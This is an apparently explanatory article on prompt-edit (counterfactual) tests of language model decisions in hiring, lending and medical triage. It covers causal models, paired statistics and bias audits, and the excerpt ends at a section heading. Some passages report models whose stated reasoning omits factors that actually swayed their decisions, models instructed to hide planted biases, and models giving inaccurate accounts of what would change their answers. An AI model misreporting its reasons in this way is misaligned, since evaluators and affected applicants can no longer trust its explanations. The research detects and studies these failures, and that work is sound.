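# Counterfactual prompt edits as tests of language model agents' decisions, with and without causal models

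## Prompt edits, causal models and three questions about a decision

In a prompt-edit test, an evaluator studies what drives a language model's decisions by running the model on two versions of a prompt that differ in a chosen detail and comparing the decisions. The method comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers answer real job advertisements with matched fictitious applications. Evaluators now use it on language models that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or sort patients by urgency. The test is cheap and easy to run, but its results are harder to interpret than they seem.

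Suppose a language model agent rejects a loan application from a woman with $5,000 in savings and an eight-month gap in her employment history. An evaluator changes the dates of one job to close the gap, leaves everything else the same and resubmits the application. This time the agent approves it. This result is not enough to conclude that the gap caused the first rejection or that the agent discriminates against people who have been ill. Explaining why requires some facts about language models and a little causal theory.

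Such tests matter because software already screens people in large numbers, and outsiders seldom see how it works. The best-known dispute is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action in a US federal court in California over the AI tools that Workday sells for screening job applicants. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California's anti-discrimination law. She also let stand a claim that the software can weed out applicants through "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history (Insurance Journal, 2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. About three weeks earlier, a magistrate judge had ruled that Workday need not hand over the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California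 Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). When a vendor can keep its own tests private, tests that outsiders can run become more valuable. Workday's tools rate and surface applicants and may not be language model agents, but the dispute involves the same inference, from a pattern of rejections to the reason for them.

### Agents, black boxes and repeated runs

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model agent is a program that gives such a model a task and some material, then acts on the model's output. A lending agent might look up a credit record, request a missing payslip and enter a decision in the lender's system. Many tests use the simplest case, a single prompt with a one-word answer.

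Evaluators usually have only black-box access, meaning they can choose the input and read the output but cannot inspect the model's internal computations or training data. Often they cannot see the lender's instructions to the model either. A prompt-edit test needs only black-box access. The agent may give a reason for its decision, but that reason is more output from the same model and can omit the factor that decided the result.

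The same prompt can produce different decisions. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the program draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most likely one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used temperature zero and describes each decision as deterministic. That is right in principle, but on a hosted service the way the server groups requests together can cause small rounding differences, which can change the answer when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied. The study reached its models through commercial hosting services, so their determinism is an assumption that repeat runs could have checked. The decisions of an agent that searches the web or queries a database can also vary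 because the results it gets back may change.

Suppose the agent in the loan example approves this applicant in 30% of runs, with or without the gap. The chance that it rejects the first version and approves the second is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. About one evaluator in five would therefore see the result described above even though the edit had no effect. If the difference holds up over many runs of both versions, the evaluator still has to interpret it.

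### A causal model of the applicant

A gap in employment does not sit in a person's life by itself. Someone out of work for eight months will usually have drawn on savings, and a structural causal model is a way of writing such dependence down. It is a set of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from its causes and from background factors, meaning influences that come from outside the model. Here is one with two variables, G for months out of work and S for savings in dollars:

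G = U

S = 12,000 − 1,000 × G + W

The background factor U stands for everything that determines how long the applicant was out of work, and W for everything else that affects her savings, such as her rent or help from her family. The numbers are invented, but the second equation is still a substantive claim that each month out of work lowers savings by $1,000.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the equation for G with G = 0 and leaving the equation for S unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes the operation as do(G = 0). The notation distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse. P(S | G = 0) is the distribution of savings among people who happen to have no gap, while P(S | do(G = 0)) is the distribution that would result if something removed everyone's gap. The two can differ if, for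 example, an illness puts someone out of work and also runs up medical bills. People without gaps then have more money partly because they were healthier, and removing the gap would not pay anyone's bills.

A counterfactual is more specific still, because it concerns one applicant and takes account of what actually happened to her. Working it out takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors. For eight months out of work the equation gives $4,000 plus W. The applicant has $5,000, so her W is 1,000.
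2. Change the variable. Set G to 0.
3. Recompute the rest. Her savings become 12,000 − 0 + 1,000, or $13,000.

If W averages zero across all applicants, the intervention do(G = 0) gives average savings of $12,000. The counterfactual gives this applicant savings of $13,000, because it keeps the value of W inferred in the first step, which represents whatever made her save slightly more than the equation predicts.

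The evaluator's edit removed the gap but left savings at $5,000 instead of recomputing them. This is an isolated edit, which changes one attribute and leaves everything that depends on it unchanged. A propagated edit also changes whatever a causal model makes dependent on the edited attribute, so here it would raise savings to $13,000 as well. How much the choice between these edits matters depends on the agent. For example, two hypothetical agents might behave as if they followed simple rules, though no real language model has such a rule written inside it. Agent A takes the applicant's savings, subtracts $500 for each month out of work and approves if at least $4,000 remains. Agent B approves anyone with savings of $10,000 or more, regardless of the gap.

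| Version of the application | Gap | Savings | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 8 months | $5,000 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Isolated edit | None | $5,000 | Approves | Rejects |
| Propagated edit | None | $13,000 | Approves | Approves |

The direct effect of a cause is its effect with the intermediate variables held fixed. The total effect is its effect through all paths. For Agent A, removing the gap raises the figure it compares with the threshold from $1,000 to $5,000 if savings are held fixed, a direct effect of $4,000. If savings also change, the figure rises to $13,000, a total effect of $12,000. For Agent B, the direct effect is zero and the whole effect is through savings.

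A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to differ. For example, Agent A would have approved the application if the gap had been two months or less. Recourse, which has its own formal theory, means actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The applicant cannot go back and work those eight months, so the explanation about the gap is of no practical use to her. But she can try to save another $3,000, which would lead Agent A to approve her despite the gap.

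### Three questions

When a prompt edit flips a model's decision, an evaluator may want to know what in the text the model responded to, what it would have decided if the person or their circumstances had been different, or whether the decision was discriminatory. The same edit can be enough to answer one of these questions but not the other two.

An isolated edit is best suited to the question about the text, which the evaluator can answer without a causal model of the applicant because the edit is a real intervention. The text is the model's only input, the evaluator controls all of it, and repeated runs show what happens when part of it changes. In a hiring study, Gao and colleagues gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black-sounding first and last name and the other a distinctively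 White-sounding one. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced the candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models from 2024 onward showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. The design is strong for measuring how each model responds to names in otherwise identical profiles.

Even here, the answer holds only for this prompt. If the loan applicant had $2,000 in savings instead of $5,000, Agent A would reject her with or without the gap. The gap would still lower her standing by $4,000, but she would fall short of the threshold even without it.

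Answering the question about the person requires the equations. An evaluator who deletes the gap from Agent B's prompt and sees no change would correctly report that Agent B does not respond to gaps in the text. But if the model above is right, the applicant would have got the loan had she stayed in work, because she would have had $13,000 in the bank. If a month out of work reduces savings by $500 rather than $1,000, the same three steps give her $9,000, and Agent B turns her down in the counterfactual too. Prompt edits cannot settle which figure is correct, because they test the language model and the figure is a fact about household finances. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, or at least an openly stated assumption.

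The name edits have the same limit. They show how a model treats one profile under two names, but not how the candidate would have fared as a person of another race. That person might have grown up in another neighbourhood and gone to another school, and the profile would then differ in more than the name.

Whether a decision was discriminatory depends on a legal or moral standard as well as on the facts. US employment law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and disparate impact arises when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In an early ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin (2024) let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because the complaint lacked facts from which a court could conclude that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. A disparate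 impact claim has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a disparity.

A name edit is a poor test of this standard. The lead plaintiff, Derek Mobley, alleges that screening tools can infer an applicant's race from details such as a zip code, a college or membership in certain groups. His own résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Changing only the name would leave Morehouse on the résumé, so a tool could pass the test perfectly and still reject graduates of Black colleges at a higher rate. If the edit did flip the decision, that would be good evidence of unequal treatment between two matched applications, and Gao and colleagues take a gap in either direction to be a failure of equal treatment. But a flip would not measure the disparity among real applicants, who do not come in matched pairs.

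The employment gap raises a different difficulty because it is not itself a protected trait. In the version of the complaint that Lin considered in June 2026, the plaintiffs describe tools that rely on "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery" (quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). But people also leave work to raise children or because an employer has closed. To infer from an agent's response to gaps that it disadvantages disabled people, an evaluator needs to know how much more common gaps are among disabled applicants. Someone must also decide whether the lender or employer has a legitimate reason to consider gaps at all.

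Causation can be hard to establish even after years of litigation. At the pleading stage, where allegations need only be plausible, Lin accepted an inference from more than 100 rejections, one of which arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied. By November 2026 the parties were arguing over proof. In opposing class certification, Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had declined to give an opinion on causation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company also argued that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not yet ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The comparison between employers resembles a test with the feature on and off, but the employers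 chose whether to switch it on, and those that did may differ from the rest in how many applications they receive or how they hire. In Pearl's terms, the comparison conditions on the feature being on, whereas an experiment would set it.

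## How a prompt-edit test is built, run and scored

Real job applicants, like the employers in Workday's comparison, differ in more ways than the one under study. Correspondence experiments avoid this because the researcher writes the applications and assigns each one a name, usually at random.

### From employers to language models

Social scientists and government agencies have run correspondence experiments on hiring, housing and other decisions for at least fifty years. In the best-known hiring study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Each résumé carried either a very White-sounding or a very African-American-sounding name, and White names drew 50% more callbacks. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback and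 the others about 15, according to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In a later, much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

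An evaluator can submit the same job application to a language model under two names and compare the answers directly, because the model keeps no memory of earlier calls unless the surrounding program supplies it. Studies of human employers mostly compare averages across different résumés, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice.

Researchers began to apply the method to language models in 2023. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. They gave GPT-3.5 the job requirements, each applicant's résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers, and asked for a hiring rating from 1 to 5. They first compared selection rates between groups, as New York City's law on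 hiring software requires. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise ones could not have distinguished model bias from differences in applicants' qualifications.

The team then turned each of 801 applications into eight synthetic ones, covering four racial groups and two sexes. They replaced the name, title, pronouns and college, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They drew the college at random from three similar Texas universities, so it could not favour any group. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the synthetic applications. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial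 gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the team reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

Gaebler and colleagues cite one other early audit with similar gaps and two with gaps in the opposite direction, although Gao and colleagues describe one of those two as finding no detectable bias. The Texas data also support the concern about Morehouse College on Derek Mobley's résumé. When the team deleted names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the groups' selection rates changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

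### Choosing the attribute and writing the edit

To build such a test, an evaluator has to choose an attribute and decide how the text will express it. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used most of the common methods in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. To change an applicant's gender, their program might change the first name Neil to Neila, replace "He/him" with "She/her" after the name, or write "male Director of Information Technology" instead of just the job title. In a loan application, it might state the applicant's ethnicity or add a sentence about religion.

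These choices affect the result. In the hiring task, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by between 2.8 and 5.1 percentage points under four differently worded gender edits. Some of that spread is sampling noise, but an evaluator who ran only one of the edits could not have seen the spread at all. Names look natural on a résumé but can signal more than race, such as class or age, while explicit labels such as "male Director" are unambiguous but rarely appear in real job applications.

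Adding a sentence carries a different risk because it can produce a compound edit, one that changes more than the intended attribute. One of the program's edits for race added a sentence describing the candidate as a proud member of Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity. The sentence signals race, but it also gives the candidate an affiliation that the other version lacks, and a recruiter might value that affiliation for its own sake. If the decision flips, the test cannot show whether the race signal or the affiliation was responsible.

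The model also has to detect the trait that the edit is meant to signal. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by giving models the edited applications and asking only for the applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases. Most of the exceptions came from weaker models that refused or gave no usable answer. Without such a check, a finding of no gap could mean only that the model did not detect the trait.

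### Running both versions and counting the pairs

Gao and colleagues ran the simplest kind of test. They told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and reply with a single word, yes or no. Each prompt contained the firm, title, location and date of a real job posting, followed by the profile of only one candidate. Tests that ask for a rating or a ranking instead can produce different results. The team wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. A program searched each reply for "yes" or "no" and discarded replies that contained neither. Discarding them is harmless if they are rare, but it hides part of the result if a model refuses to answer more often under one name than another.

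GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same decision in 22,628 pairs. The other 1,396 are discordant pairs, in which the two versions received different decisions. The flip rate is the share of all pairs that are discordant, here 5.8%. Of the discordant pairs, the model advanced only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443. The signed gap is the approval rate for the versions with White-sounding names minus the rate for those with Black-sounding names. Pairs with matching decisions cancel out, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

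To judge whether 953 against 443 could be chance, the team used a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose the names gave neither group an advantage. Each discordant pair would then be like the toss of a fair coin, and 1,396 tosses should produce about 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed 953 is more than 13 standard deviations too high. McNemar's statistic expresses the same comparison as one number. With b for the pairs that favour one group and c for those that favour the other, it is

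χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 adjusts slightly for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Here the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 is significant at the conventional 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than one time in twenty.

The coin-toss argument depends on the pairs being independent, and four pairs that share a job posting may not be. Gao and colleagues therefore drew whole postings at random 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The resulting 95% interval, 1.82 to 2.43 points, is almost identical to the one from the simple calculation, so sharing a posting made little difference here.

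The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its significance, and reporting it only in points hides how large it is relative to the approval and rejection rates. The study notes that 2.12 points is more than the 1.6-point gap Kline and colleagues found when they compared applications for similar jobs at the same employer. But GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, while human employers call back a much smaller share. In Boston and Chicago, a gap of about 3.2 points meant 50% more callbacks for applicants with white-sounding names. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 2.12 points meant only about 2% more approvals for candidates with white-sounding names, but about a quarter more rejections for those with Black-sounding names.

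### Flip rates, signed gaps and the later models

The table gives the counts for five of the fourteen models, and the flip rates and statistics calculated from those counts. A positive gap favours White-sounding names.

| Model | Release | Advanced only the White-sounding name | Advanced only the Black-sounding name | Flip rate | Signed gap (points) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
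| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | 47 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 | 104 |

An evaluator needs both the flip rate and the gap between groups. GPT-3.5-turbo and GLM-5.1 have nearly the same flip rate but favour opposite groups. GPT-oss-120b changes its answer five times as often as Gemma-4-31B but shows no clear gap, while Gemma-4-31B shows a small gap that chance cannot explain.

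GPT-oss-120b might favour Black-sounding names for some jobs and White-sounding names for others, or it might be unstable and react to almost any change in the prompt. Kline and colleagues saw something like the first pattern among human employers, where the average gap between men and women was insignificant but individual firms differed widely. A baseline rewording, which changes the prompt's wording but is meant to preserve its meaning, helps to separate the two possibilities.

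Of the thirteen models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names at the 5% level and four showed no clear gap. But fourteen tests at that level carry about an even chance of at least one false alarm. Seven of the nine gaps remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The study also has gender results for thirteen models, with 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku, which had shown no clear gap on race, had the largest gender gap, at 5.80 points.

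Gao and colleagues read the results as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes in safety training after 2023 may have caused it. The reversal within their panel is clear, but the panel has only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5-turbo and found that it favoured women and minority applicants. Their audit of eight models included two of Anthropic's models from 2023 as well, Claude Instant and Claude 2. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, and they used different jobs, application materials and answer formats. One of these differences was enough to change the sign of the result, so a model's release date does not reliably predict which group it will favour.

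### How many pairs a test needs

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was so large relative to the noise that a much smaller test would have found it. How much smaller depends on the flip rate. If n is the number of pairs and d the share that are discordant, the signed gap has a standard error of about √(d/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, an evaluator needs the true gap to be at least 2.8 standard errors. That figure is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin that ensures 80% of tests will clear it. Squaring 2.8 and rearranging gives

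n ≈ 7.85 × d / gap²

With 5.8% of pairs discordant, detecting a 2-point gap requires about 1,100 pairs (7.85 × 0.058 / 0.02²). Detecting a half-point gap requires sixteen times as many.

| Share of pairs discordant | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 1,100 pairs | 4,600 pairs | 18,000 pairs |
| 20% | 3,900 pairs | 15,700 pairs | 63,000 pairs |

An evaluator who tries a name swap on 50 résumés therefore learns almost nothing about gaps of the size these studies report. Running the same 50 pairs many times measures the model's response to those applicants more precisely, but they remain a small sample of the people the model will judge.

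Even with 24,024 pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-oss-120b runs from 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names to 0.27 points in favour of White-sounding ones. A lender or employer that processes a million applications could therefore still be treating several thousand of them differently.

### A search that proposes its own edits

All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the suspicion as well as the testing. They were looking for influences that a model leaves out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. They call such an influence an unverbalized bias, and by "bias" they mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair. The search has five steps:

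1. Generate hypotheses. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but none of the tested model's answers, and lists concepts that might sway a biased reader. For each concept it writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it.
2. Write and vet the pairs. A second language model follows those instructions to produce two versions of each application. A third rates up to 100 pairs per concept from 1 to 5 according to how cleanly they isolate the concept. A concept goes forward only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.
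3. Remove openly stated factors. The tested model decides on unedited applications and explains itself. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the search drops that concept.
4. Test in stages. The tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and the number doubles at each stage. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts, decides whether the gap is significant. The program stops early when the evidence is already strong, or when the chance of ever reaching significance falls below 1%.
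5. Look for unstated reasons. At every stage, a language model reads the reasoning behind the decisions that flipped. If the tested model cited the concept in more than 30% of them, the search drops it. Whatever is still significant at the end counts as an unverbalized bias.

Vetting removed 235 of 556 concepts overall and almost two thirds of those in hiring. Most of the examples the team describes were edits that changed more than one thing at once. Longer résumés, for instance, also contained more achievements. An edit for school prestige gave one candidate a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other an associate degree from a community college, so the degree level changed along with the school.

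The team ran the search on seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hiring task used existing résumés, while the loan and university applications were synthetic.

| Task | Applications | Models that favoured women | Models that favoured minority applicants | Other unstated influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Fluent Spanish (1 model) |
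| Lending | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | Proficient English (3 models), formal tone (2 models) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

The search returned 52 biases, with an average size of 3.4 points. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minority applicants, as in most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' study. The best argument for an automated search is that it found effects of language and tone, which a conventional audit of race and gender would have missed. In one pair, Gemma 3 27B refused a $73,937 vacation loan when the applicant wrote casually, and gave the loan's purpose as a red flag. It approved the same loan for the same finances when the applicant wrote formally.

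To test the search, the team planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and got the direction of all 34 right. It correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly. Testing three tasks on seven models cost about $5,000, or $97 per bias found.

A concept missing from the results may still affect decisions, because the search discards influences that are acknowledged in the model's responses. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, but the search dropped the concept because the responses openly discussed location. The search reported no biases for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, mostly because its responses discuss race and gender so freely. Applicants' likely minority status came up in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with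 6% for GPT-4.1. The filter also sometimes counts a remark that ethnicity is irrelevant as giving ethnicity as a reason. An evaluator who wants to find every influence on a decision also needs the results that this search discards.

The effect sizes also need careful interpretation. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict thresholds suppress borderline results. Strict thresholds cause a search to miss real effects, but they also tend to inflate the effects it reports, since a weak effect passes only when chance has exaggerated it. The team's own check suggests that this matters. They rewrote the edits three times for four hiring concepts that the search had flagged and five that it had not, then ran every version on Gemma 3 12B. The effects averaged about 1.6 points for the flagged concepts and about 2.0 for the others. One gender edit had an effect of 2.0 points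 in two rewrites and 0.2 in the third.

A third of the 52 reported effects have a 95% interval that includes zero, which seems to contradict their significance. This happens because the team calculated the intervals as if the two versions had gone to unrelated groups of applicants, so differences between applicants do not cancel out as they would in a paired analysis. McNemar's test accounts for the pairing, so it is the better guide here.

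Some of the applications describe unlikely people. In the paper's lead example, an added sentence makes an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu. Another pair concerns a janitor in Dayton, Ohio, who earns $156,564 a year and wants to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspicious and rejected the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. The example fits a wider pattern, since this edit produced a gap of 6 points across 1,490 pairs, the largest in the lending task. But lenders rarely see such applications, and a model may rely more on ethnicity when the rest of the file makes little sense. The vetting step misses this problem because it checks only for unrelated changes between the versions, not whether either could describe a real applicant.

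### Starting from a behaviour

An evaluator may instead have a single strange decision and no idea what caused it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for this situation called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations with users, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

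One investigation began after Gemma 3 27B made an error explaining a user's script. The script had a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named max and min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs a and b, the error occurred once in 30 responses. The names upper and lower brought it back, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. The agent concluded that the model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

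Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured rates as ground truth, but not the conclusion drawn from them. Anyone can repeat the experiment and count the errors, and the count does not depend on the investigating agent's skill. The conclusion also covers names that nobody tried and gives a reason for the pattern. The team expects many such explanations to be partly wrong or to omit an important cause. Similarly, if closing the employment gap raised the loan applicant's approval rate from 30% to 80%, the increase would be a measurement, while "the agent penalises illness" would be only one possible explanation for it.

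The measured rate applies only to the edit as written. If the agent changed two things at once, the rate is correct but does not show which change mattered, so the team used language models to filter out confounded edits before building its evaluation set. It also removed unstable behaviours, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after almost any edit.

CHIVE can find only large effects. With 30 responses to each version, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of up to 13 points. CHIVE therefore counts a behaviour as changed only if its rate moved by at least 50 points and as unchanged if it moved by no more than 15, and it excludes everything in between. A test this small would miss a 2-point gap between names, but comparing thousands of résumé pairs would do little to explain why a model made one particular mistake.

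### Asking the model which edit would matter

Asking the model itself what would have changed its decision would take less work. The answer is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, and an evaluator can test it by making the suggested change and running the model again in a fresh conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models and three simple prediction tasks in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. One task was to judge whether a person had heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the others concerned incomes and house prices. Because each task had only two to four inputs, the team could run every possible case and find the smallest change that flipped each decision.

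When simply asked for a change that would flip the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but they changed more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet in the heart disease task its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient change by half the full range of the data on average. When asked how a cheap house could have counted as expensive, it often proposed the largest house in the dataset. A patient or borrower would learn almost nothing from such an answer about where the decision changes, even though the answer is true.

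When the team asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often suggested changes too small to flip the decision. On the income task, the share of suggestions that flipped it fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9% without the instruction. The team reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the failed suggestions still failed under every wording, so unstable decisions do not explain the failures. In 30 reasoning traces from another model, the team found no attempt by the model to predict its own decision. Telling that model to make the prediction raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

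Karvonen and colleagues asked newer models an easier yes-or-no question, whether one specific edit would change the behaviour. They then trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on the results of CHIVE experiments. Both became substantially better at predicting the effects of unseen edits, including edits to a different kind of prompt. They predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations and had no special knowledge of either model. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong models with confident claims that were often wrong.

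The team also tested whether a model has inside knowledge of its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on experiments about themselves and on experiments about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. At least for these two small models, a self-report about a prompt edit was no more accurate than a prediction from another model trained to make it. An evaluator who can query the model can run the edit instead of relying on either.

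## Separating the edited attribute from sensitivity to any rewording

A language model that changes its answer when an evaluator changes a patient's gender might have changed it after any edit of the same size. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this possibility on 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from the MedQA dataset in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. When they swapped every gendered word, the smaller of two DeepSeek-R1 models changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. When they instead reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer to 14.1%. A difference that small could easily be chance, but an evaluator who had run only the gender swap might have concluded that gender often sways the model's diagnoses.

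### Why every edit is a compound edit

Even if an evaluator signals an applicant's race without adding extras such as a fraternity membership, the model may react to the particular words used to signal it. The same value of an attribute can be expressed in different text. To describe a patient as a woman, for example, the evaluator can write "F" after her age, use "she" throughout or add a sentence stating her gender.

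Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* illustrates it with breastfeeding. A mother who starts breastfeeding may stop early or continue for at least three months, and she may also use formula or feed breast milk from a bottle. The effect of "starting breastfeeding" on a baby's weight at three months therefore depends on what the mother does next. The versions are interchangeable only if they all lead to the same outcome, an assumption called treatment-variation irrelevance. When this assumption fails, the treatment is a compound, and its overall effect is an average over the versions that depends on how common each version is.

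Yang and colleagues argue that every prompt edit is a compound treatment of this kind, because an attribute can reach the model only through some choice of words. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) give good evidence that the choice matters in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They put questions about health, salaries and the law to three models in 14.8 million prompts, signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how far each signal moved the answers. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when race was signalled in the same way, but the shifts for users of the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66 when it was signalled in two different ways. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users under some signals and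 White users under others.

Causal inference offers three responses. A researcher can specify the treatment so precisely that its remaining versions all have the same effect, show that the effect is stable across versions, or find conditions under which an average over versions is meaningful. Yang and colleagues describe their method as a form of the third. They estimate how much change a harmless rewording would have produced and check whether the edit produced more.

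### A rewording of the same size

The baseline rewording should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. In a medical triage task, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions about whether patients could look after themselves at home, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a full rewrite would therefore understate the swap's effect, and comparing a much longer edit with a one-word paraphrase would overstate that edit's effect.

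The matching works as follows:

1. A program measures what share of the prompt's tokens the edit changes.
2. A second language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrases the original prompt, with instructions to keep the meaning and change the same share of tokens.
3. The program measures the result and sends it back for another attempt, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt gets that close, the program keeps the closest one that does not exceed the target.
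4. The tested model answers the original, edited and paraphrased prompts, and the evaluator compares how far each change moved the output.

This worked well for the gender edits in the triage task, where 196 of 200 paraphrases met the target. It worked badly for edits to a patient's writing style, which often changed more than half the tokens. Among all edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases met the target, and the rest changed too little.

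The method also matches only the amount of change, not its kind. One prompt came from a 28-year-old whose arms hurt after sneezing. The gender swap and the matched paraphrase each changed one token, but the paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. This slightly changes the symptom itself, and a triage decision could reasonably depend on it.

### Measuring how far the output moves

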